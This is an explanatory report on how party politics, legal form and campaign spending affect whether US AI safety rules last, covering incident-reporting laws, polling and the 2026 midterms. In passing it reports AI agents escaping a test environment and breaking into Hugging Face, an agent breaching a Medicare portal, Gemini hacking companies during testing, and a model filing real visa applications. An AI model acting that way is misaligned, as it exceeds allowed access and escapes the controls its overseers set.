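# How party conflict and divided authority affect whether AI safety rules last

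## What it means for an AI safety rule to last

AI safety rules are the requirements and promises that governments use to try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. They cover steps such as testing a model before release, publishing a plan for managing its risks, and telling the authorities when something goes wrong. The United States began writing such rules in 2023. Some are no longer in force, some have been narrowed, and a few are about to take effect. These differences are due in large part to politics, specifically who has the votes to change a rule and which level of government has the final say.

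Several American institutions share that power. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, writes federal law and sets each agency's budget. The president signs or vetoes bills and directs the federal agencies, which carry out the laws and fill in their details. Courts can strike down a law or an agency's action. Each state has its own legislature and governor and can pass laws unless federal law prevents it. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president.

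The Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### The four parts of durability

An AI safety rule's durability is how long it stays in effect, keeps its original requirements, has a funded office to run it, and is enforced when companies break it.

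Political scientists have no single definition of policy durability. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, collects several. Some scholars count the years a law survives without significant change, others look at how well it resists erosion, and a few expect a durable policy to grow stricter. The chapter also treats a policy's outcomes as part of its durability. For AI rules, it is clearer to treat outcomes separately, since a law can stay intact and still fail to prevent an accident.

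Scholars often call a policy durable only if it outlasts at least one electoral cycle. The main state laws on frontier developers are too new to have done so. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and comparable laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

A rule can last in some respects but not in others. Colorado still has an AI law, but in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a notice-based replacement for the state's broad 2024 act that, in the view of the privacy group EPIC, removes many of the safety and testing requirements, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). CAISI survived the change of president in 2025 and gets $10 million a year, but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according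 to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Its staff kept evaluating models internally after administration officials told the office to halt its public reports, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

California's SB 53 is harder to classify. By the four-part test it has lasted so far, but state officials said that the best-known AI incident of its first year fell short of the threshold for a mandatory report, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts. In that incident, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law was in force and nobody had weakened its text. The case resembles what *The Quest for Durability* calls drift,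 in which a policy stays the same while the world changes, as when a welfare benefit fails to keep up with inflation.

### Six forms, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

How much effort it takes to end a rule depends first on its legal form.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company agreement | Companies, often at a government's request | Any company, by ceasing to comply |
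| Executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies) | The president | The same or a later president, by signing another order; a court, if the order is unlawful |
| Agency guidance (published advice without legal force) | A federal agency | The agency or its superiors, by withdrawing the document |
| Binding regulation | A federal agency, under a power that a statute gives it | The agency, by repeating the full rulemaking procedure; a court; Congress |
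| State statute | A state's legislature and governor | The same legislature and governor, by a new law; a court; Congress, by overriding it |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Congress and the president, by a new law; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |

A duty to report serious AI incidents exists or has a sponsor at almost all of these levels, but its strength varies considerably.

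When reporting is voluntary, the company decides when to report an incident and whom to tell. OpenAI and Google both delayed reporting incidents without breaking any enforceable promise. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

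Written promises do little to change this. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on internal controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes the accord's wording. The article's writer, whose team at CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, negotiated binding agreements with companies, notes that the signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and that "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly.

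An executive order has more weight, though mainly inside the government. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, opens by invoking the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States." A president needs an existing legal power to impose a new duty on private companies, and the order sets up a framework for "voluntary" oversight, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A president faces few obstacles to issuing an order. The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, and Trump signed the final text on June 2. A president can end an order just as quickly. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists President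 Biden's main AI order of 2023 as "defunct" because Trump revoked it on returning to office.

The White House has so far relied on an announcement, rather than an order, to get AI incidents reported. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had just set up, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defense official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At the end of November Fischer and Presta could still find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Compliance therefore seems to depend on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president.

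Within days, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (CAISI's parent body), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on training and evaluating AI agents. They define an incident as any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator set up, even if no one outside the company is harmed. The agencies also invite reports of near misses. Hoefer thinks the definition covers an episode in which an Anthropic model, told to fill in a practice form, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A company that ignores the guidance breaks no law, and the agencies can withdraw it whenever they or the White House choose.

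A binding regulation is much slower to make and to remove. The agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and give reasons for its final text. It must repeat these steps to repeal the regulation, and a court can reject the repeal if the reasons are poor. Congress can cancel a recent regulation more quickly, by simple majorities in both chambers, if the president agrees. No agency has issued a general incident-reporting regulation for frontier AI, and an agency would need a statute that authorizes one. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would provide that authority. The Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

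In the United States today, the duty to report AI safety incidents has legal force through state statutes. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law replace the 15 days with 72 hours. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. No federal official can cancel these laws by signature. But Fischer and Presta report that all three states use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The widest definition is in guidance that is not legally binding.

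The ranking is rough at this point because a state legislature with a determined majority can rewrite its own law in one session, perhaps faster than a federal agency could repeal a regulation. Colorado's lawmakers rewrote their AI act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled.

A federal statute is the hardest kind of rule to undo. Both chambers must pass the same repeal and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The same obstacles make it hard to pass a law in the first place, and there is currently no federal law on incident reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create a national duty to report incidents, but it has not become law.

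Federal statutes can displace state laws, which is called preemption. A federal floor displaces only weaker state laws, while a federal ceiling also displaces stricter ones. If Congress adopted Moran's seven-day deadline as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California could not keep its 15-day one. A ceiling would displace both. The FRONTIER Act as introduced looks more like a ceiling because it would bar new substantive state obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan's November 19 outline calls for a floor.

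Lawmakers can also include a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, had a clause that would have ended its preemption of state laws on how companies build AI models after three years unless Congress extended the period.

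### What legal form leaves exposed

A strong legal form protects a rule's text better than it protects the money or people behind it. Congress authorizes a program and its spending level in one law, then provides the money in a separate appropriation, usually for one year. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the authorized amount at $20 million. If the bill passed, an administration could no longer abolish the office on its own, but the office would still receive only what Congress appropriated. Transformer stresses that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on CAISI's findings, and the bill by itself would not change that.

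A single duty often rests on more than one form of rule, and the meaning of the stronger one can then depend on the weaker one. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's own definition covers the case. Non-binding European Commission guidance clarifies that cybersecurity breaches count. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Officials could narrow such a duty by revising the guidance, without changing the statute.

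Some weak legal forms last longer than their legal standing would suggest. *Executive Action That Lasts* attributes this to results that are expensive to reverse. When a new president inherited the border wall, for example, the government had already acquired land for it, so a complete reversal would have cost taxpayers money. Ending a reporting duty would involve little such expense, so its survival probably depends more on its legal form than a wall's does. A reporting duty also lacks natural defenders. *The Quest for Durability* notes that rules that concentrate costs on a small group and spread benefits thinly over everyone else tend to produce organized opponents. Frontier AI rules fit that description closely.

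Public attention can make up for some of this. When an issue has high salience, meaning that voters and politicians give it a lot of weight compared with other issues, officials have a reason to act and find it harder to repeal a rule quietly. In October 2026 the disclosure demand and the agencies' guidance both came within days of Anthropic's account of the visa applications. An administration can issue such demands and guidance in a week, and can drop them as quickly once attention moves elsewhere.

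### When a lasting rule is a bad one

A rule can last and still do harm. *The Quest for Durability* describes farm and transport policies that locked in pollution for decades, so that environmentalists' main task became dislodging them. A poor AI rule could become entrenched in the same way, and AI changes faster than farming does. New York's law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. If developers learn to get equally dangerous capabilities from less computing, models with those capabilities will fall below the threshold without any legislator voting to exempt them.

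Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI models, argues that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them is futile. It praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one fixed public standard, that catastrophic risk be adequately mitigated, and leaving the test methods to competing, licensed private verifiers. Fathom helped develop this approach and has an interest in its success, but its concern about frozen rules is fair.

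Whatever makes a rule easy to update also makes it easy to weaken. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department could lower its thresholds as new dangers appeared, but a later secretary could raise them until hardly any model qualified. *The Quest for Durability* discusses a compromise that locks some parts of a policy in place and leaves others open to revision, though it calls the claim that effective policies work this way largely untested. For incident reporting, a legislature might fix the duty to report and the office that receives the reports, and let experts revise the definition of an incident. But that definition largely determines what must be reported. California's law has a reporting duty and a deadline, but its definition was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in. A state can fix such a mistake by amending its own law. If Congress wrote the same definition into a federal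 ceiling, fixing it would take another act of Congress.

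## How AI safety becomes a party issue

Lawmakers' ability to pass, correct or repeal a rule depends partly on whether the two parties have taken opposite sides on it. Political scientists call the process by which parties come to hold opposed positions polarization. On AI, this process started late. In May 2024, *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) described a dispute that still divided members within each party. Some politicians trusted government to write good AI rules, and others thought such rules would mostly shield large companies from competition. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wanted a new federal agency for AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, preferred to give existing agencies more resources.

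National leaders have since moved somewhat apart. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety," and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, read both events as signs that an early period of cooperation was ending. They study state legislatures to try to explain why the cooperation existed and what ends it.

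### How a new issue picks up old quarrels

When a new issue reaches a legislature, it is not yet associated with a party. Members have no voting record on it, few lobbyists have taken sides, and no committee is clearly responsible for it. Legislators and advocates have to decide what the problem is, what the law should do about it, whose testimony to hear, and which existing policy area the bill belongs to. Jacobson and colleagues call these four choices partisan triggers because each can connect the new issue to something the parties already fight about. They traced the choices through four case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

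The outcome in Idaho depended on how the problem was defined. In 2019 the state's Republican-dominated legislature considered a bill on the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The original text required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters warned of racial bias, while opponents denied that it existed or called it speculative, and the bill narrowly cleared its committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then emphasized a different complaint, that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. He dropped the proof requirement but kept the provision for public access to the software's documentation. The amended bill passed unanimously.

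In Illinois, Republican support for rules on AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. Both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers that rely solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to a state department. A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

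Two Colorado bills show the sharpest contrast in who takes part. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill on the use of AI and other data tools in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later the legislature considered a bill to pause police and public school purchases of facial recognition systems. Six academics supported it, and the only two opposing witnesses came from the security industry, including one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The state's association of police chiefs also encouraged a pause. This time Republicans split, and some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted yes.

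Business lobbying can also pull Republicans toward regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the Idaho bill. Its members lose customers when courts release people based on a risk score, so they had a commercial reason to want the software opened to inspection.

The last trigger is the policy area. Political scientists use the term "policy subsystem" for the committees, agencies, lobbyists and experts that regularly deal with an area such as policing or insurance. AI can belong to many subsystems, so advocates can choose the one where the politics are most favorable. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping." In the older idea of venue shopping, advocates instead choose an institution, such as a court or a particular committee. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so it did not become purely a fight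 over criminal justice. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union brought up a lawsuit over Medicaid decisions informed by algorithms. The Idaho bill then looked like a measure on government use of AI in general, and legislators who had opposed it took an interest.

Sponsors of rules for frontier developers have the same choice. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that after the 2026 election Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, spoke of AI mainly as a cyber defense problem. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. If the theory is right, a requirement to report AI incidents should attract more Republicans as a cyber defense measure than as a task for a new regulator.

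The case studies only loosely support this prediction. None of the four concerns frontier models, and several triggers usually changed together. Colorado's 2022 bill addressed a different problem from the 2021 bill, in a different policy area and with different witnesses, and it restricted public agencies rather than companies. The comparison cannot show which of these differences split the Republicans. The study also covers only enacted laws, so it leaves out any bill that party conflict blocked.

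### What 129 legislators can tell us

Jacobson and colleagues paired the cases with a survey of state legislators about AI. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 legislators to take part, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. Among all respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant party difference. When asked to choose whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or easy to address, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose "a major concern". They disagreed more about the role of government. Most Democrats (67%) preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, while 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight and 8% preferred to let industry regulate itself. Republicans were about 31 percentage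 points less supportive of building up the government's own AI expertise, and they ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice. Democrats were also more likely to think that the risks outweighed the benefits for police AI (51%, compared with 18% of Republicans) and autonomous weapons (65%, compared with 29%).

Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, so the combined percentages lean toward Republican views. The party shares imply about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, sampling error alone puts a margin of roughly 18 points on any difference between them. The 29-point gap on formal regulation exceeds that margin, but the findings of "no significant difference" are much weaker evidence, because a sample this small would usually not reveal a real gap of 10 points.

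Legislators who answered the emailed survey about AI probably care more about it than the 98% who did not, and the margin of error doesn't account for that bias. The sample resembles the full population of legislators in gender, chamber and length of service, but it may not in its opinions on AI. Nobody from California or Texas took part. The survey is most useful as a record of how some interested legislators thought before ChatGPT appeared, and the argument relies more on the case studies.

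Evidence from the following year shows that the gap between the parties can also shrink. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, though the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

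### What each party's voters want

The best repeated measure of public opinion by party is *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Researchers asked a probability-based panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. They interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. The share who said "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The rise for the whole sample, 2.5 points, was within sampling error. In the summer, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said "too much." Most Republicans who did not say "too little" thought the current amount was about right.

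Other pollsters asked about narrower choices. The University of Georgia interviewed 1,000 likely Georgia voters in October 2026 for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers a poll in which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about reviewing advanced models before release. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 2,509 adults nationwide, whom University of Maryland researchers reached through online panels that people join by choice.

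| Position | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia only | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| The US should coordinate with other countries, rather than act independently | Fox News | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
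| A formal review of the most advanced models before wide release | Miami Herald | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | Fox News | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| A new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | Program for Public Consultation | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation | 82% | 78% | 4 |

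The gap depends heavily on the wording. Nearly four in five Republicans favored a treaty in the Maryland survey, but only about two in five chose international coordination in the Fox one. The Maryland researchers brief people on a proposal before asking their opinion, and they asked about the treaty by itself. Fox asked people to choose between coordination and national independence, which brings in an older party divide over foreign policy. The Maryland figure is a better guide to what Republicans might accept after hearing a case for it. Voters are more likely to encounter the issue as Fox framed it during an election campaign.

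People who agree that government should regulate AI can still disagree about who should do it and how. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI in December 2025. Asked who should oversee the technology, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When the Annenberg researchers asked in the spring whether federal or state government should take the lead, a third of respondents had no answer. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported on an AP-NORC poll showing that, by October 2026, large majorities in both parties thought it highly important to keep AI under human control. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm. A senator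 can therefore vote against a particular safety bill and still truthfully claim to share most voters' view of AI.

An experiment shows more clearly what people want before politicians take sides. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, to choose between invented AI policies shown in pairs. The researchers varied the policies' features at random to measure how much each one mattered. People chose policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than policies aimed at innovation. Those who placed themselves on the left and those who placed themselves on the right preferred the same kind of policy.

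### What happens when a party endorses a proposal

Lundgren and Tallberg's invented policies were not labeled with a party, as real bills are. The direct way to test the effect of a label is to tell some people, chosen at random, that Democrats back a proposal and tell others that Republicans do. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two such experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement. Support fell significantly among people who learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. The effect may differ in size for AI, a newer issue on which people may hold less firm views. If it runs in the same direction, the small gaps in the table could widen once party leaders campaign on opposite sides of a bill.

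Democrats and Republicans already differ more on AI regulation when a survey question names politicians. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that in the spring survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among eight issues, with gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was almost three times the gap on whether government had done too little. Much of it surely reflects general feelings about Trump and Harris, and a campaign over an AI bill would draw on the same feelings.

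People seem to trust the regulator more when their own party is in power. In January 2026, 57% of voters who identified with Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly, compared with 36% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures opinion daily, shows Republican support for developing AI passing Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Trump's election. The project offers the hypothesis that people warm to powerful technologies when their own party governs. Opinions of AI companies can also divide by party. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. For Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration over safeguards on its technology, the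 gap was 1 point.

### Divisions inside each party

Neither party is united enough to give its voters one clear signal. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people who shape AI politics into six groups, several of which do not match a party. One group, the "Tech Right", includes the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz but also OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its members want a single federal law that overrides state laws, and the group funds campaign groups that work in both parties.

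Trump is close to this camp. After the midterms he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence," the administration's term for AI. Other Republicans object to the alliance with the industry. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a report from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, criticizes Republican leaders for twice trying to slip a ban on state AI regulation into bills that Congress had to pass. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators liable for harm.

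Republican voters give these critics some support. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a 2025 poll for a children's advocacy group in which Republicans opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 50% to 31%. Among all voters, 86% prioritized protecting children online over avoiding regulation for the sake of growth. The Senate later struck the ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that people agreed more strongly with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Andreessen. The institute campaigns on this question, and the statements differed in content as well as author, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the messenger. It still suggests that a Republican who wants AI rules has an audience in the party.

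The Democratic split is partly about closeness to the industry. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, set up a commission on AI and "the innovation economy." *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025), an article in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, details the objections. One co-chair, Josh Gottheimer, was a former Microsoft executive who held a large amount of the company's stock. Another objection concerned a 2024 bill that Lofgren wrote with Obernolte for a federal center to develop voluntary safety standards with companies. Critics of the industry saw the bill as a favor to it, though someone who wants the government to keep testing AI models could see it as a modest success.

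At that point Jeffries had taken no position on whether Congress should override state AI laws. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 56% of Democratic voters in a survey by the progressive group Demand Progress wanted him and his Senate counterpart to fight the idea. Winning Congress has made the party's other disagreements more pressing. MeriTalk reports that on the first day of the new Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development, with the approval of Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, proposes enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) describes further Democratic disagreements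 over licensing, liability, taxes and a bank-style federal charter for AI firms.

These divisions slow each party down, but they also make cross-party bills possible. Obernolte and Trahan could write the FRONTIER Act together because neither party had a fixed position that ruled it out. The National Law Review counts the act, along with an AI Kill Switch Act and child-safety legislation, among the bipartisan proposals that the Senate's 60-vote rule favors.

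### Whether ownership by one party helps or harms

Voters do not yet see AI as either party's issue. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle it better, Democrats led by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. Democrats have more reason to claim the issue, since 65% of Democratic voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their 2026 vote, compared with 39% of Republican voters. People who want strong safety rules disagree about whether to welcome Democrats claiming the issue.

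People who fear that AI safety will become a party issue often cite gun control. Before the 1980s, American officials mostly treated gun control as a matter of crime prevention and public safety. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention, members shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and gun control gradually became a test of party identity. State laws then diverged. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others let courts remove guns from people the courts consider dangerous. If AI followed this path, one party might come to oppose safety rules in general, and a developer's duties would depend on which party had won the last election.

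The analogy with guns has limits. Millions of Americans own guns and organize around them, while the few companies that develop frontier AI have money but no comparable membership. Polarization also need not end agreement on every measure, since voters in both parties still support some gun restrictions, such as those on people under domestic violence restraining orders.

One argument for making AI safety a party issue is that a party gives time, staff and votes to an issue it owns, while a cause with mild support in both parties is easy to ignore. Colorado's insurance law passed without Republican support. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* finds that states under Democratic control are more likely to establish AI policies, though Jacobson and colleagues see no clear effect of one-party government in the research on adoption. Winning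 bipartisan support can also require weakening a bill. Idaho's sponsor won a unanimous vote after he gave up the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that many such agreements are a "pseudo-consensus," in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one.

Relying on one party helps a law pass more than it helps the law last. Democrats enacted the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes, and it survived a repeal attempt in 2017, after millions of people had gained insurance through it. They also passed large clean-energy subsidies without Republican votes in 2022, and a Republican Congress cut many of them back in 2025, even though companies had already invested because of them. A duty to report AI incidents has no comparable group of beneficiaries, so it would probably be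 easier to repeal than either law.

Making AI safety a Democratic issue would achieve little in Congress for the next two years, because most bills still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. United Republican opposition could block even a modest reporting requirement. In a state where one party holds the legislature and the governor's office, the majority can pass a stronger rule alone, and polarization is much less of an obstacle until that party loses an election.

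## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on congressional elections while both parties were still divided over AI. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Unlike a party's super PAC, which tries to win seats for that party, a single-issue super PAC tries to elect members of both parties who agree with it on one subject or would at least rather not fight over it.

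### The crypto industry's method

In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry provided the model for the AI industry's campaign spending. Crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, and affiliated committees spent $133 million on congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). They supported friendly candidates in both parties and opposed a few prominent critics. They spent $10 million on attacks that helped defeat Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat, in California's Senate race, and $40 million in Ohio to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who led the Senate Banking Committee. The ads focused on issues that would sway local voters, which rarely included crypto.

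The attacks also served as a warning. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose this way may decide that a regulation bill is not worth the risk, so a super PAC with a lot of money can affect policy even where it spends nothing. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safety rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties feared a repeat of Fairshake. This influence is hard to measure from election results, because they don't show which bills legislators were afraid to introduce.

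### Industry money on both sides

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to apply the same method to AI. One of its strategists, Josh Vlasto, also works for Fairshake, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are major donors to both. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the two men gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It supports Republicans through a committee called American Mission and Democrats through one called Think Big.

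Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. The group is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, and has an arm for each party. It supports transparency requirements for frontier developers and limits on chip exports, and it opposes overriding state laws, according to HR NEWS (2026). By September its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. The midterm fight was therefore largely between two parts of the AI industry, both with commercial interests in the outcome.

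Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's own money paid for campaigning. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) describes Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, as funded by Anthropic. By July, the tracker Citation Needed listed about $23 million in industry contributions to Public First's two party arms. Even if Public First kept to the condition, a gift that covers a group's other costs frees other donors' money for campaigns.

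Leading the Future's fundraising totals may also include money that donors have promised but not yet given. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the $140 million as committed, and Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

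| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than $140 million announced by April 2026 | $80 million by September 2026 (nonprofit arm) | Axios; Scripps News |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| Spent on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him | NDTV Profit |
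| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

The side that wanted stricter rules thus spent at least as much as its opponents. Stan reports that a separate tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. That is well below the two networks' combined total, probably because the networks' own figures include spending other than ads for and against candidates. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state politics.

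### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the state's RAISE Act. When he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. Its ads attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that has a contract with the federal immigration agency. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that contract, and noted that a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future.

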